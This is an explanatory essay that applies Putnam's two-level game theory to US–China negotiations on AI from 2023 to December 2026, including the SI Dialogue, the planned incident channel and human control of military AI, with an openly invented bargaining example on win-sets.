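# Two-Level Game Theory and US–China Negotiation on AI

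## The theory of two-level games and the US–China AI talks so far

Two-level game theory is a political science framework for explaining how governments reach agreements with one another. It holds that a leader who negotiates abroad bargains at two tables at once, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home who can block the agreement or fail to carry it out, such as legislators, government agencies, party figures and industries. A deal has to be acceptable at both tables. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gave the theory its name and most of its vocabulary.

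The United States and China have talked on and off about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023. When their leaders agree on something, others in Washington and Beijing must then accept it, and Putnam's theory is an attempt to include this second step in the analysis.

Earlier scholars mostly ran the causation one way. Some explained foreign policy by domestic politics, and others explained domestic politics by pressure from abroad. A good deal of the literature treated the state as a single actor with a single view of its interests. Putnam thought this plainly wrong: on nearly every important issue, the people at the top of a government disagree about what the national interest requires, so "the state" ought to take a plural verb. He took his starting point from a 1965 study of labor negotiations by Richard Walton and Robert McKersie. (A former US labor secretary,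 John Dunlop, is supposed to have remarked that a deal between two sides usually takes three agreements, one across the table and one on each side of it.)

### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam built the theory around one case, the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. The world economy was in trouble after the first oil shock, and the governments of the big economies blamed each other. The Americans wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to raise growth elsewhere. German and Japanese officials replied that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, complained that America imported too much oil, while President Jimmy Carter's energy program was stalled in Congress.

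At the summit, the leaders traded commitments. Schmidt promised extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of GNP, Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. Unusually for a summit, the three governments then did almost everything they had promised.

Putnam's explanation is that each government already contained a faction that wanted, for domestic reasons, what the foreigners were demanding. In Bonn, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry had argued privately for stimulus, partly with the 1980 elections in mind. The Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in the governing coalition, and the bankers opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end and "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favored. In Tokyo, the trade ministry and its business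 allies used American pressure as an argument against the Ministry of Finance. One insider there attributed the result 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics; an official at the trade ministry guessed fifty-fifty. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to put more pressure on Washington about oil.

Carter's promise was the one most likely to fail. Opponents in Congress had blocked the freeing of oil prices under Nixon and Ford, and continued to do so under Carter. The other delegations knew this, and whether Carter could deliver was a major issue throughout the talks. In April 1979 he settled on gradual decontrol by administrative action, with prices due to reach world levels by October 1981. That was later than he had promised, and it delayed the painful part until after the 1980 election. Germany and Japan had long since enacted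 their own parts of the deal, so Carter could have broken his promise and still kept the benefits of theirs. But Putnam reports that virtually nobody on either side of the argument inside the administration treated the Bonn pledge as irrelevant.

Putnam concedes that his main claim, that these policies would very probably not have happened without the summit, is a counterfactual and hard to establish. He also designed the theory to explain Bonn, so its fit with the theory is not an independent test. Bonn does show the mechanism in enough detail to make clear what the theory's terms refer to.

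### Putnam's model

Putnam divides a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents decide separately whether to accept it. He adds that real talks do not follow this order. Leaders consult people at home before they travel and float possible terms to see who objects, and the expectation of a refusal at Level II can end the talks at Level I before any vote.

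One person, the chief negotiator, sits at both tables. In the basic version of the model this person has no preferences and simply wants a deal that the constituents will like. (Schmidt already breaks that assumption, since he wanted the stimulus himself. Putnam relaxes it later in the article.)

Putnam uses "ratification" much more broadly than constitutional law does, to mean any decision at Level II, formal or informal, that an agreement needs in order to win endorsement or take effect. Examples include a two-thirds vote in the US Senate and the cooperation of an agency that would have to carry out the agreement. A ratifier is any person, body or group at home whose refusal would stop the agreement or its execution. Congress was a ratifier of Carter's oil promise while the promise depended on legislation, but it had much less of a veto once he took the administrative route.

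Ratification also doesn't have to be democratic. Putnam assumes only that one can reduce different kinds of political power to a common measure and count them like votes. The theory can cover China only because of this assumption, but it is a large one, and easier to make about a legislature than about the inner circle of a ruling party.

The model's one formal rule is that both sides must ratify the identical text, so domestic actors at Level II can only accept or reject it. Any amendment reopens the talks. If the German parliament had halved Schmidt's stimulus, for example, that would have counted as a rejection of the Bonn package unless Carter and Fukuda accepted the change.

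Under this rule, ratifiers have to compare the deal with the no-agreement outcome, which is what they expect to happen if the talks fail, rather than with the deal they would have written. A legislator may therefore vote for a deal they dislike because the alternative looks worse, or reject one they rather like because the status quo is comfortable.

Now take every agreement that the negotiators could conceivably reach, and put each one to a country's ratifiers for a yes or a no. The ones that would pass make up that country's win-set. If *W*<sub>US</sub> is the American win-set and *W*<sub>CN</sub> the Chinese one, an agreement can survive in both countries only if it belongs to both:

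*W*<sub>US</sub> ∩ *W*<sub>CN</sub> ≠ ∅

Overlapping win-sets are necessary for an agreement but don't guarantee one. Two governments may fail to find the overlap because neither knows for certain where the other's win-set ends, or often where its own does. Putnam notes that if negotiators did know, they would never bring home a deal that their ratifiers would reject.

Larger win-sets make agreement more likely, other things being equal, because they are more likely to overlap.

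The relative size of the win-sets also affects who gets the better terms, and a small win-set can be an advantage. A negotiator with difficult ratifiers can resist demands by saying, truthfully or not, that the proposal would never pass at home, while one whose ratifiers would accept almost anything has no good answer when the other side asks for more. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument nearly thirty years before Putnam, and it is now called the Schelling conjecture.

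Putnam illustrates the two propositions with a line. Country X's favorite outcome is at the left end and country Y's is at the right. X's ratifiers will accept anything from the left end up to some limit, and Y's will accept anything from the right end down to some limit. Any deal where these two ranges overlap can pass in both countries. If Y's ratifiers become harder to please, their limit moves to the right. The overlap then loses the part X liked best, so any deal the two sides reach will tend to be better for Y. But if Y's limit moves past X's, the ranges no longer overlap, and no deal can pass in both countries.

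The model also distinguishes two ways a government can break a promise. In voluntary defection, the government could keep its word but decides it would gain more by breaking it. In involuntary defection, the government fails to deliver because ratifiers at home refused or withdrew their approval.

Putnam did not claim to have a finished theory. He wrote of the two tables that "metaphors are not theories," and he expected exact solutions for such games to be difficult to derive. He offered a set of questions to ask about any proposed agreement. Answering them requires knowing exactly what the agreement is, which takes some work to establish for the US–China talks on AI.

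### The talks under Biden, 2023–2024

The AI agreements between Washington and Beijing so far are at most political commitments, meaning public undertakings that are not legally binding and need no vote. No AI agreement with China has gone to the Senate. In most cases there is no shared document. Each government publishes its own account of a meeting, called a readout, and a careful reader treats only the points that appear in both as agreed.

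The talks began in November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, during that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the American wording, given in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), both leaders "affirmed the need" to bring together government experts on the risks of advanced AI systems.

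The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after months of preparation. It was the two governments' first meeting devoted to AI. The Chinese team came from several bodies, including the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; the Cyberspace Administration; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. By the American account, the two sides exchanged views on their approaches to AI safety and risk management. As China-US Focus (2024) noted, the meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, and nobody had expected any.

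Both governments were polite about the talks afterwards. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive." Each side also signaled that it would like to continue.

The most specific undertaking of the Biden period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, during the APEC summit. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently. The Chinese readout also included the point about nuclear weapons. People often call this the Biden–Xi statement, though the leaders signed no joint document and neither readout described how to verify compliance.

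### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. AI came back onto the leaders' agenda when he visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated 17 May, opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the fall.

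Reports conflict on what the two leaders agreed about AI, but they probably did not sign a pact. Some news aggregators reported a signed AI safety pact, while other reports described only an intention to set up a protocol. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two heads of state had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. The Chinese government published his remarks on gov.cn. Guo would probably have announced a pact if the leaders had signed one.

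Events over the summer also indicate that the firm result of the Beijing summit was a promise to hold talks, much as at Woodside two and a half years earlier. Two months after the summit, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) still called the dialogue "proposed" and discussed what it should cover. On 21 July, Reuters published the first report of a concrete plan for the talks, according to Asia Times (2026). In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cited two sources for a session in the middle of that month, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. These would be the first official talks between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office.

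### Washington, September 2026

The two teams met on the weekend of 19–20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit. It is hard to tell whether this was the separate AI session Chen had described. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) put AI in the headline but described the exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent called the meeting "very successful," according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

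Trump then lowered expectations. On 24 September, with Xi already in Washington, he said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is," and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

Two days later, however, both governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Chinese text. The technology site ChinaTechNews reprinted the key sentences of both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the two versions are close enough to compare line by line.

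| Point | White House text | State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
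| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one, for SI incidents | Agree to establish one, for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, unlike the older technical term "superintelligence," which means a machine far more capable than any human. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new name. The State Council's text does not support this, since it uses "AI" throughout. The two governments' accounts match on substance, which makes the SI Dialogue and the incident channel the best-documented results of the talks since 2023.

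Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the "next round" for November. This wording suggests that both governments counted the September weekend as a first round, although neither text states this explicitly.

The two governments had agreed to create a channel, but neither text describes one in operation. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what kind of notice each side would give. By 17 November, seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

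The summit also addressed military risk. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This was again a promise of a future document, and it concerns military crises in general, with no specific mention of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the visit as otherwise producing no major breakthroughs.

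### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the coming Shenzhen summit in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the summit would "advance" the new dialogue, and he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews repost, quotes him at greater length. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips again.

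Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the APEC summit that China was hosting. The three accounts of what they agreed on AI do not match.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the security risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control." Trump names super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The account presents these as each leader's own remarks to the other. It reports agreement only on mapping out an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

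The second account comes from Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the "minimum guardrails" of the headlines to an interview he gave to NBC. His quoted words are weaker than the headline. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," Trump said, and he added that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum. The same day he declared that he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it. Xinhua's readout does not mention guardrails. Most likely, the two men shared a sentiment but have not yet agreed on its content.

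Bessent gave the third and most specific account on CNBC the day after the summit. According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he listed among the trip's major achievements an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But he described the scope of the commitment in two different ways in the same interview, first applying it to "any military decisions" and then saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A targeting decision in a small skirmish falls under the first version but probably not the second. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

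In Lima in 2024, both governments' readouts used the same sentence on human control, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Bessent described human control over military operations in general, and Xi's remark in the Chinese readout was broader still, with no mention of the military. The Shenzhen understanding would be the larger commitment if it holds, but the two governments have not published a shared sentence about it.

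### What was still open in early December

The September texts promised a round of the SI Dialogue in November, but English-language coverage up to 5 December does not establish whether it took place. EconoTimes still listed it as due on 17 November, two days before the leaders met. Neither Xinhua's readout of the summit nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview the day after mentions a round. Coverage of Bessent's New York speech may explain some of the confusion. He had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarized this as "a new Shenzhen dialogue," as though the summit itself were the round. Bessent and Chinese officials may also have discussed the same issues in Shenzhen without calling it a round. It is safer to treat the November round as unconfirmed until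 one of the governments reports a session.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf club in Miami. Both governments agreed to the meeting in September. On 5 December the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Trump had announced in a Florida speech that Xi would attend (*Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*, "Xi Jinping will take part in the G20 in Florida," 2026). Reuters expected the leaders to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and did not list AI among the topics.

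## Estimating which terms both sides could accept, with a worked example

An analyst can apply the theory to a proposed deal by estimating each country's win-set and looking for an overlap. Putnam's article implies a procedure for this but does not set one out. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026 is a convenient example because the two governments have not yet published rules for it.

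### From a proposal to two win-sets

The estimate starts with the terms in dispute, because almost anyone can support "an incident channel" in general. People will disagree about which incidents require a warning, how quickly it must come, and how much a government has to reveal about the AI system involved. Each of these terms can be mild or demanding, and a ratifier who accepts the mild version may refuse the demanding one.

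The next step is to write down the no-agreement outcome separately for each ratifier, since people in the same government often expect different things to happen if the talks fail. *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (Sheng, 2025) warns that distrust could leave the United States and China with separate, isolated AI systems, which would harm science and growth in both countries. It also describes a belief on both sides that whoever misses the strategic window in AI loses competitive dominance. An official who fears isolation will accept many unwelcome terms to get an agreement. One who thinks their own country is winning the race loses little if the talks fail, and may prefer that they do. These two officials could vote differently on the same draft even if they agree on what every clause means.

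The next step is to estimate whether each ratifier gains or loses. A strict rule on warnings might benefit a country overall but force one agency to give up secrets. If that agency has to operate the line, its losses affect the deal's chances more than the country's net gain does.

The last step is to mark the worst terms that each ratifier would still prefer to no agreement. If several ratifiers must all consent, the hardest to please sets the country's limit. Within a voting body, the member whose vote completes the required majority sets the limit. For a treaty in the US Senate with all 100 senators voting, that is the 67th senator, counting from the most favorable, so the views of the remaining 33 don't affect the limit.

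### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam argues that a win-set's size depends on the preferences and possible coalitions of people at home, the institutions through which they decide, and the negotiators' strategies.

The first of these factors includes what constituents would lose if talks failed. The less a constituent stands to lose, the fewer deals that constituent will accept. Putnam compares this to a strike, which a family with two incomes can afford more easily than a family with one. He applies the same reasoning to countries and expects a relatively self-sufficient one, such as the United States, to sign fewer agreements and bargain harder over those it does sign. If he is right, that is discouraging for talks between two economies as large as those of the United States and China.

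Putnam calls a dispute homogeneous when everyone at home wants more of the same thing, and gives the US–Soviet arms talks of the 1970s as an example. No American senator was likely to complain that a treaty cut Soviet weapons too deeply. Hawks and doves disagreed only about how far to push, given the risk that the talks would break down. In such a dispute, the more a negotiator wins abroad, the better his chances of approval at home. He will find hardly any allies on the other side, and division at home mostly makes agreement harder.

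Other disputes divide the home side over what to want. Putnam calls these heterogeneous. In 1919 some Americans opposed the Versailles Treaty because it was too harsh on Germany, and others because it was too lenient, so any change that won votes from one group lost votes from the other. This sounds worse for the negotiator, but it can actually make a deal easier. Putnam shows this with a small example, in which constituents rank two possible agreements, A and B, against no agreement:

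| Share of constituents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | No agreement | B |
| 45% | B | No agreement | A |
| 10% | B | A | No agreement |

In a yes-or-no vote, A passes with 55 percent (the first and last groups), and B passes with 55 percent (the second and last groups). Both agreements are in the win-set, so the negotiator can agree to whichever one the other country will accept. Now suppose the country is nearly united: 90 percent rank A first, no agreement second and B last, while the last group, the remaining 10 percent, keeps its original preferences. A passes unanimously, but B gets only 10 percent, so the nearly united country has a smaller win-set than the divided one.

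An agreement on AI could involve both homogeneous and heterogeneous disputes. Rules on what each government must disclose about its most advanced models are probably homogeneous, since few people in Washington would object that Beijing had revealed too much. Chip exports probably divide the American side, because companies that sell chips and officials who worry about their military use want opposite things. It helps to identify the kind of dispute before estimating limits, because a country's win-set has one limit in a homogeneous dispute, on the side of the other country's demands, but may have a limit at each end in a heterogeneous one.

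The size of the win-set also depends on who takes part. People with a lot at stake are more likely to take part. Publicity brings in others, who tend to worry less about failing to reach an agreement, so a public fight usually shrinks the win-set. Putnam cites this as one reason diplomats value secrecy. He gives the example of the secret American and Iranian bargaining in the 1980s over arms for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, but the talks collapsed as soon as the public learned of them. Woodrow Wilson instead sought publicity in 1919, touring the country to rally new supporters for the Versailles Treaty, but he failed to get it ratified.

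Institutions affect the win-set most visibly through voting rules. A two-thirds requirement almost always leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority. Jimmy Carter, who needed 67 Senate votes for the Panama Canal Treaty, called the minority's power to block a treaty an "unhappy and unique feature of our democracy." Informal practices also affect the win-set. Strong party discipline widens the range of deals for which a leader can count on support, while the Japanese custom of seeking broad consensus before acting narrows it. Some agreements need approval at several stages. For instance, a change to European farm policy needed the approval of every member government in the Council of Ministers, and each government needed support at home.

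A leader who depends less on constituents has a larger win-set. The drawback, Putnam points out, is that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have trouble credibly claiming that domestic politics rules out a bad deal. By this reasoning, Beijing should find it easier than Washington to accept an agreement, but harder to cite domestic opposition as a reason to refuse one. This holds only if the Chinese leadership really is as free of domestic constraint as the word "dictatorship" implies, which cannot be determined from the theory.

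Negotiators also try to change win-sets directly, for instance by offering benefits to wavering ratifiers. Some of their tactics conflict. A leader who denounces the other country in public looks tougher in the negotiations, but may harden opinion at home against the compromise he later wants to sign.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating the rules of the incident channel, and a single scale from 0 to 100 can describe every possible set of rules. The text Beijing would write if it could dictate the result is at 0, and Washington's is at 100. The dispute is homogeneous, so everyone in Washington prefers higher numbers and everyone in Beijing prefers lower ones.

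The US leader would accept any deal at 20 or above, and China's leader would accept any deal at 80 or below. At exactly 20, the US leader is indifferent between signing and walking away. If the two sides settle on *x*, the US leader gains *x* − 20 compared with no agreement, and China's leader gains 80 − *x*.

Any number from 20 to 80 leaves both leaders at least as well off as no deal. To say which one they will choose, we need a theory of bargaining. The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known one in 1950. He asked what a reasonable solution would have to look like, and listed four conditions:

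1. The two sides should not settle on a deal if another one would be better for both.
2. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally.
3. Changing the units in which either side's gains are measured should make no difference.
4. Removing options that the two sides would not have chosen anyway should make no difference either.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions: choose the available deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. Here the product is

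(*x* − 20)(80 − *x*).

The product of the two sides' gains is 20 × 40 = 800 at 40, 30 × 30 = 900 at 50, and 40 × 20 = 800 at 60. The maximum is at 50, so the Nash solution is the midpoint of the range.

If the US Senate must also approve the deal and will pass only deals at 40 or above, deals between 20 and 40 are no longer possible. The leaders would still choose 50, because the product still peaks there and the Senate prefers that deal to no agreement. Humphreys explains in *Strategic Ratification* that in most formal models of ratification, a ratifier affects the outcome only if it prefers no agreement to the deal the negotiators would otherwise have reached.

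If the Senate insists on at least 60, it would vote down a deal at 50, so the leaders have to choose a deal from 60 to 80. The product of their gains falls as *x* rises above 50, so the best available deal is at 60. Compared with a deal at 50, the US leader's gain rises from 30 to 40 and the Chinese leader's falls from 30 to 20. The president gets better terms because the Senate is much harder to please than he is, as the Schelling conjecture predicts.

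Suppose next that Chinese ratifiers refuse anything above 55. The Senate needs at least 60, so the two win-sets no longer overlap and no deal can be ratified. Both leaders still prefer every deal between 20 and 80 to failure, but the five-point gap between their ratifiers prevents one. If the US leader signed at 55 anyway, hoping the Senate would relent, he would risk an involuntary defection.

### How far the result depends on the bargaining rule

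Nash's fourth condition makes the Senate's limit of 40 irrelevant, but that condition is open to doubt. When the Senate rules out everything below 40, China loses its best outcomes. A Chinese negotiator who could once have hoped for 20 can now hope for 40 at best. It seems plausible that he would lower his expectations and accept somewhat worse terms.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky built a rule on this intuition in 1975. Under their solution, each side receives the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for, given that the other side must still prefer the deal to no agreement. Without a Senate, each leader could hope for a gain of 60, and equal fractions again give 50. With the Senate's limit at 40, the US leader can still hope for 60 (a deal at 80), but the Chinese leader can hope for only 40 (a deal at 40). The solution is the *x* for which

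(*x* − 20) / 60 = (80 − *x*) / 40.

This gives *x* = 56. The gains are 36 and 24, each 60 percent of the most that leader could have gained. The same loose limit that changed nothing under Nash's rule now gives Washington six more points.

| Ratifiers' limits | Deals still possible | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Senate needs at least 40 | 40 to 80 | 50 | 56 |
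| Senate needs at least 60 | 60 to 80 | 60 | 65 |
| Senate needs at least 40, Chinese ratifiers at most 55 | 40 to 55 | 50 | 48 |
| Senate needs at least 60, Chinese ratifiers at most 55 | None | No deal | No deal |

When the Senate asks for 60, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Washington more than that, at 65. When both countries have loose limits, as in the fourth row, the Chinese limit slightly more than cancels the American advantage.

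It is hard to say which rule is closer to how governments behave. Nash's has extra support because economists later showed that if two equally patient sides take turns making offers, and both lose from delay, their deal approaches Nash's solution as the time between offers shrinks. However, governments rarely negotiate in such an orderly way.

The answer also depends on assumptions unrelated to ratifiers. In the example, each leader values every point on the scale equally. Suppose instead that the Chinese leader cares a lot about getting some gain and much less about enlarging it, so that his gain is the square root of 80 − *x*. Without a Senate, Nash's rule then gives 60. This ten-point shift is as large as the one the strict Senate produced, and it comes from a feature of one leader's preferences that an analyst would struggle to measure.

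I would therefore trust such an estimate much more on whether a deal is possible than on its exact terms. Only the limits determine whether a deal is possible, but the terms also depend on the bargaining rule and the shape of the gains.

Even the limits can mislead if the scale is too simple. Humphreys criticizes most models of ratification for placing every agreement on one line. If two negotiators stuck at 55 and 60 add a second issue, they might find a package that both sets of ratifiers prefer to failure. So "No deal" in the last row of the table means no deal on this issue alone.

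Humphreys also objects that most models give ratifiers a single take-it-or-leave-it vote. In practice, a rejection often leads to new negotiations. A Senate that prefers a deal at 50 to no deal may still vote it down if it expects a deal at 58 next year. Humphreys' model allows for this, and in it a ratifier can improve its negotiator's terms even when it prefers every possible deal to the status quo.

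The scale also leaves out third countries. Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, added allies to the framework as a separate level after studying the US–Soviet talks of the 1980s on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe. European governments and peace movements influenced the American position in those talks, though they belonged to neither side's Level II in Putnam's sense. An AI agreement that involved chips would raise the same problem, because companies outside both countries make many of them.

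### When the leader is the obstacle

So far the leaders have been easier to please than their ratifiers. It can also be the other way round. In the opening chapter of *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993), a collection of case studies on two-level games, Andrew Moravcsik used the term "acceptability set" for the agreements that the leader personally prefers to no agreement. It is separate from the win-set, which depends on the ratifiers. A deal needs to be in both. (Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, uses "domestic win-set" for the overlap of the two, which is handy but invites confusion with Putnam's term.)

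In the fourth row of the table, the Senate would pass anything from 40 up, and Chinese ratifiers would accept anything up to 55. Ratifiers in both countries would therefore accept a deal at 50. But if the US leader personally insists on 60, he will never submit such a deal, and the talks will fail even though ratifiers in neither country have rejected anything.

Putnam thinks this is roughly what happened to the Versailles Treaty in the United States. By the best evidence he knows of, perhaps 80 percent of the public and of the Senate would have supported the treaty with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted them. Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing."

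A leader's own limit affects the terms differently from a ratifier's limit at the same number, because Nash's rule measures the leader's gain from his own limit, while a ratifier's limit only removes options. When the Senate needed 40 and the US leader would have taken 20, the rule still gave 50. If the leader himself won't go below 40, his gain is *x* − 40, and the product (*x* − 40)(80 − *x*) peaks at 60. An analyst who records "Washington's minimum is 40" without saying whose minimum it is could therefore mispredict the deal by ten points.

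Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, describes a leader's veto as "gatekeeping" and argues that it is often easier to use abroad than at home, because the leader can drop a proposal without publicity or formal debate. When ratifiers would accept several different deals, the leader also chooses which one they vote on. Moravcsik expects leaders to use international talks to loosen the constraints on them at home, and he tests this on four decisions in the history of the European Community. His model is about democracies, so his list of the resources that leaders exploit may not apply to Beijing, though the power to decide what goes forward probably does.

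To explain why a leader might refuse a deal that would pass, Putnam suggests looking at what the leader gets out of it. An agreement may make him popular, help him win a domestic argument, or serve his own idea of the national interest. It may also threaten the coalition that keeps him in office. Putnam cites two scholars who studied the 1978 talks between Bonn and Washington on the neutron bomb. They judged that a Christian Democratic government in West Germany might have been able to ask for the American weapons on its soil, but that this was nearly impossible for the Social Democrats. Asking for the same weapons would have meant offending their own supporters.

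A leader's reputation can also change which terms ratifiers will accept. Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that this effect is much stronger in democracies than elsewhere. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leaders do, so when a dove, who favors cooperation anyway, proposes a deal with a rival, they can't tell whether the deal is wise or the leader merely likes deals. When a hawk proposes one, they can infer that the case for it is strong. A hawk is therefore better able to get a deal approved, though more reluctant to sign one.

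In the example, a hawkish US president can reach an agreement that a dovish one cannot, even though the hawk personally demands more. Suppose the dove would accept 20, but the Senate demands at least 60 and Chinese ratifiers will accept no more than 55. No deal is possible. A hawk who wants at least 30, but whose endorsement persuades the Senate to accept 50, makes deals from 50 to 55 possible, and Nash's rule picks 55.

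Goldfien expects the opposite pattern where leaders don't face competitive elections. The public can't remove these leaders. Party or military elites sometimes can, but they tend to know as much about foreign affairs as the leader does, so a hawk's endorsement gives them no new information. Cooperation then depends on whether the leader wants it. Goldfien supports the theory with two cases in which an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Both are successes with the predicted pairing, so they can show how the mechanism works but not how often other pairings succeed. They also concern the easing of whole rivalries, a far bigger step than agreeing on rules for a hotline. For an AI agreement, the theory gives a reason to study the American president's effect on Congress and to look more directly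 at what China's leader wants.

### Can anyone know a win-set in advance?

An obvious objection to this approach is that nobody can observe a win-set. If a deal passes, the analyst says it was inside both win-sets, and if it fails, that it was outside one of them. An account that fits every possible result explains nothing. Putnam himself made the same complaint about theories based on "state strength," which he said come close to tautology because scholars infer a state's strength from whether it got its way.

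Past research gives the objection some support. Knopf notes that the new findings in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* came from the case studies and were not derived from the theory beforehand. That is a respectable use of a framework, but not a test of it. A better test compares governments that face different ratifiers in the same talks. König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, studied such a case, the negotiations on the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty, and examined, among other things, whether hawkish parliaments affected their governments' bargaining power. Such a comparison works only if the researcher measures the parliaments' positions separately from the outcome.

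Putnam says that any testable version of his theory needs an account of who has power at home and what they want. An estimate for a single deal can also be tested if the analyst bases that account on evidence that existed before the deal and, before the result is known, writes down the limits of what each side could accept.

Past votes, where they exist, are the best evidence of what ratifiers will accept, because the people casting them had to choose. In 1978, a German official trying to judge whether Carter could lift oil price controls might have checked how often Congress had blocked the step. The official would have correctly concluded that Congress was opposed but still predicted the wrong outcome, because Carter ended up acting without a vote. So an analyst has to list the ratifiers before studying their votes, and the list has to cover every route by which the leader could carry out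 the promise.

Bills show what their sponsors would refuse, often in exact language. For example, a bill to forbid sharing test results with a foreign government suggests that its sponsors would reject an AI deal that required such sharing. But legislators introduce many bills for show. A committee vote is stronger evidence than a press release, and a bill with sponsors from both parties is stronger evidence than one with a single sponsor.

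Public statements are plentiful and easy to make, so they can be a poor guide to what a government will accept. Two days before Trump's government announced an agreement in September 2026, anyone who had read his remark about leaving AI "exactly where it is" as a limit would have predicted no agreement. Statements are more useful when they are specific, when the speaker repeats them to different audiences, and when abandoning them would embarrass the speaker.

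Budgets are useful evidence because money spent on one thing is not available for another. If both governments paid for staff and equipment for the incident channel, that would suggest the agencies concerned had accepted it. An unfunded promise may mean that an agency is resisting, or only that the promise came too late for the current budget.

Polls are the weakest guide to which terms a ratifier would accept, because most respondents have never seen the terms and the public seldom makes the decision. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles even though roughly four-fifths of Americans favored some version of it. Polls are still useful when a leader fears the voters, and questions about a specific trade-off are more useful than questions about trust in China.

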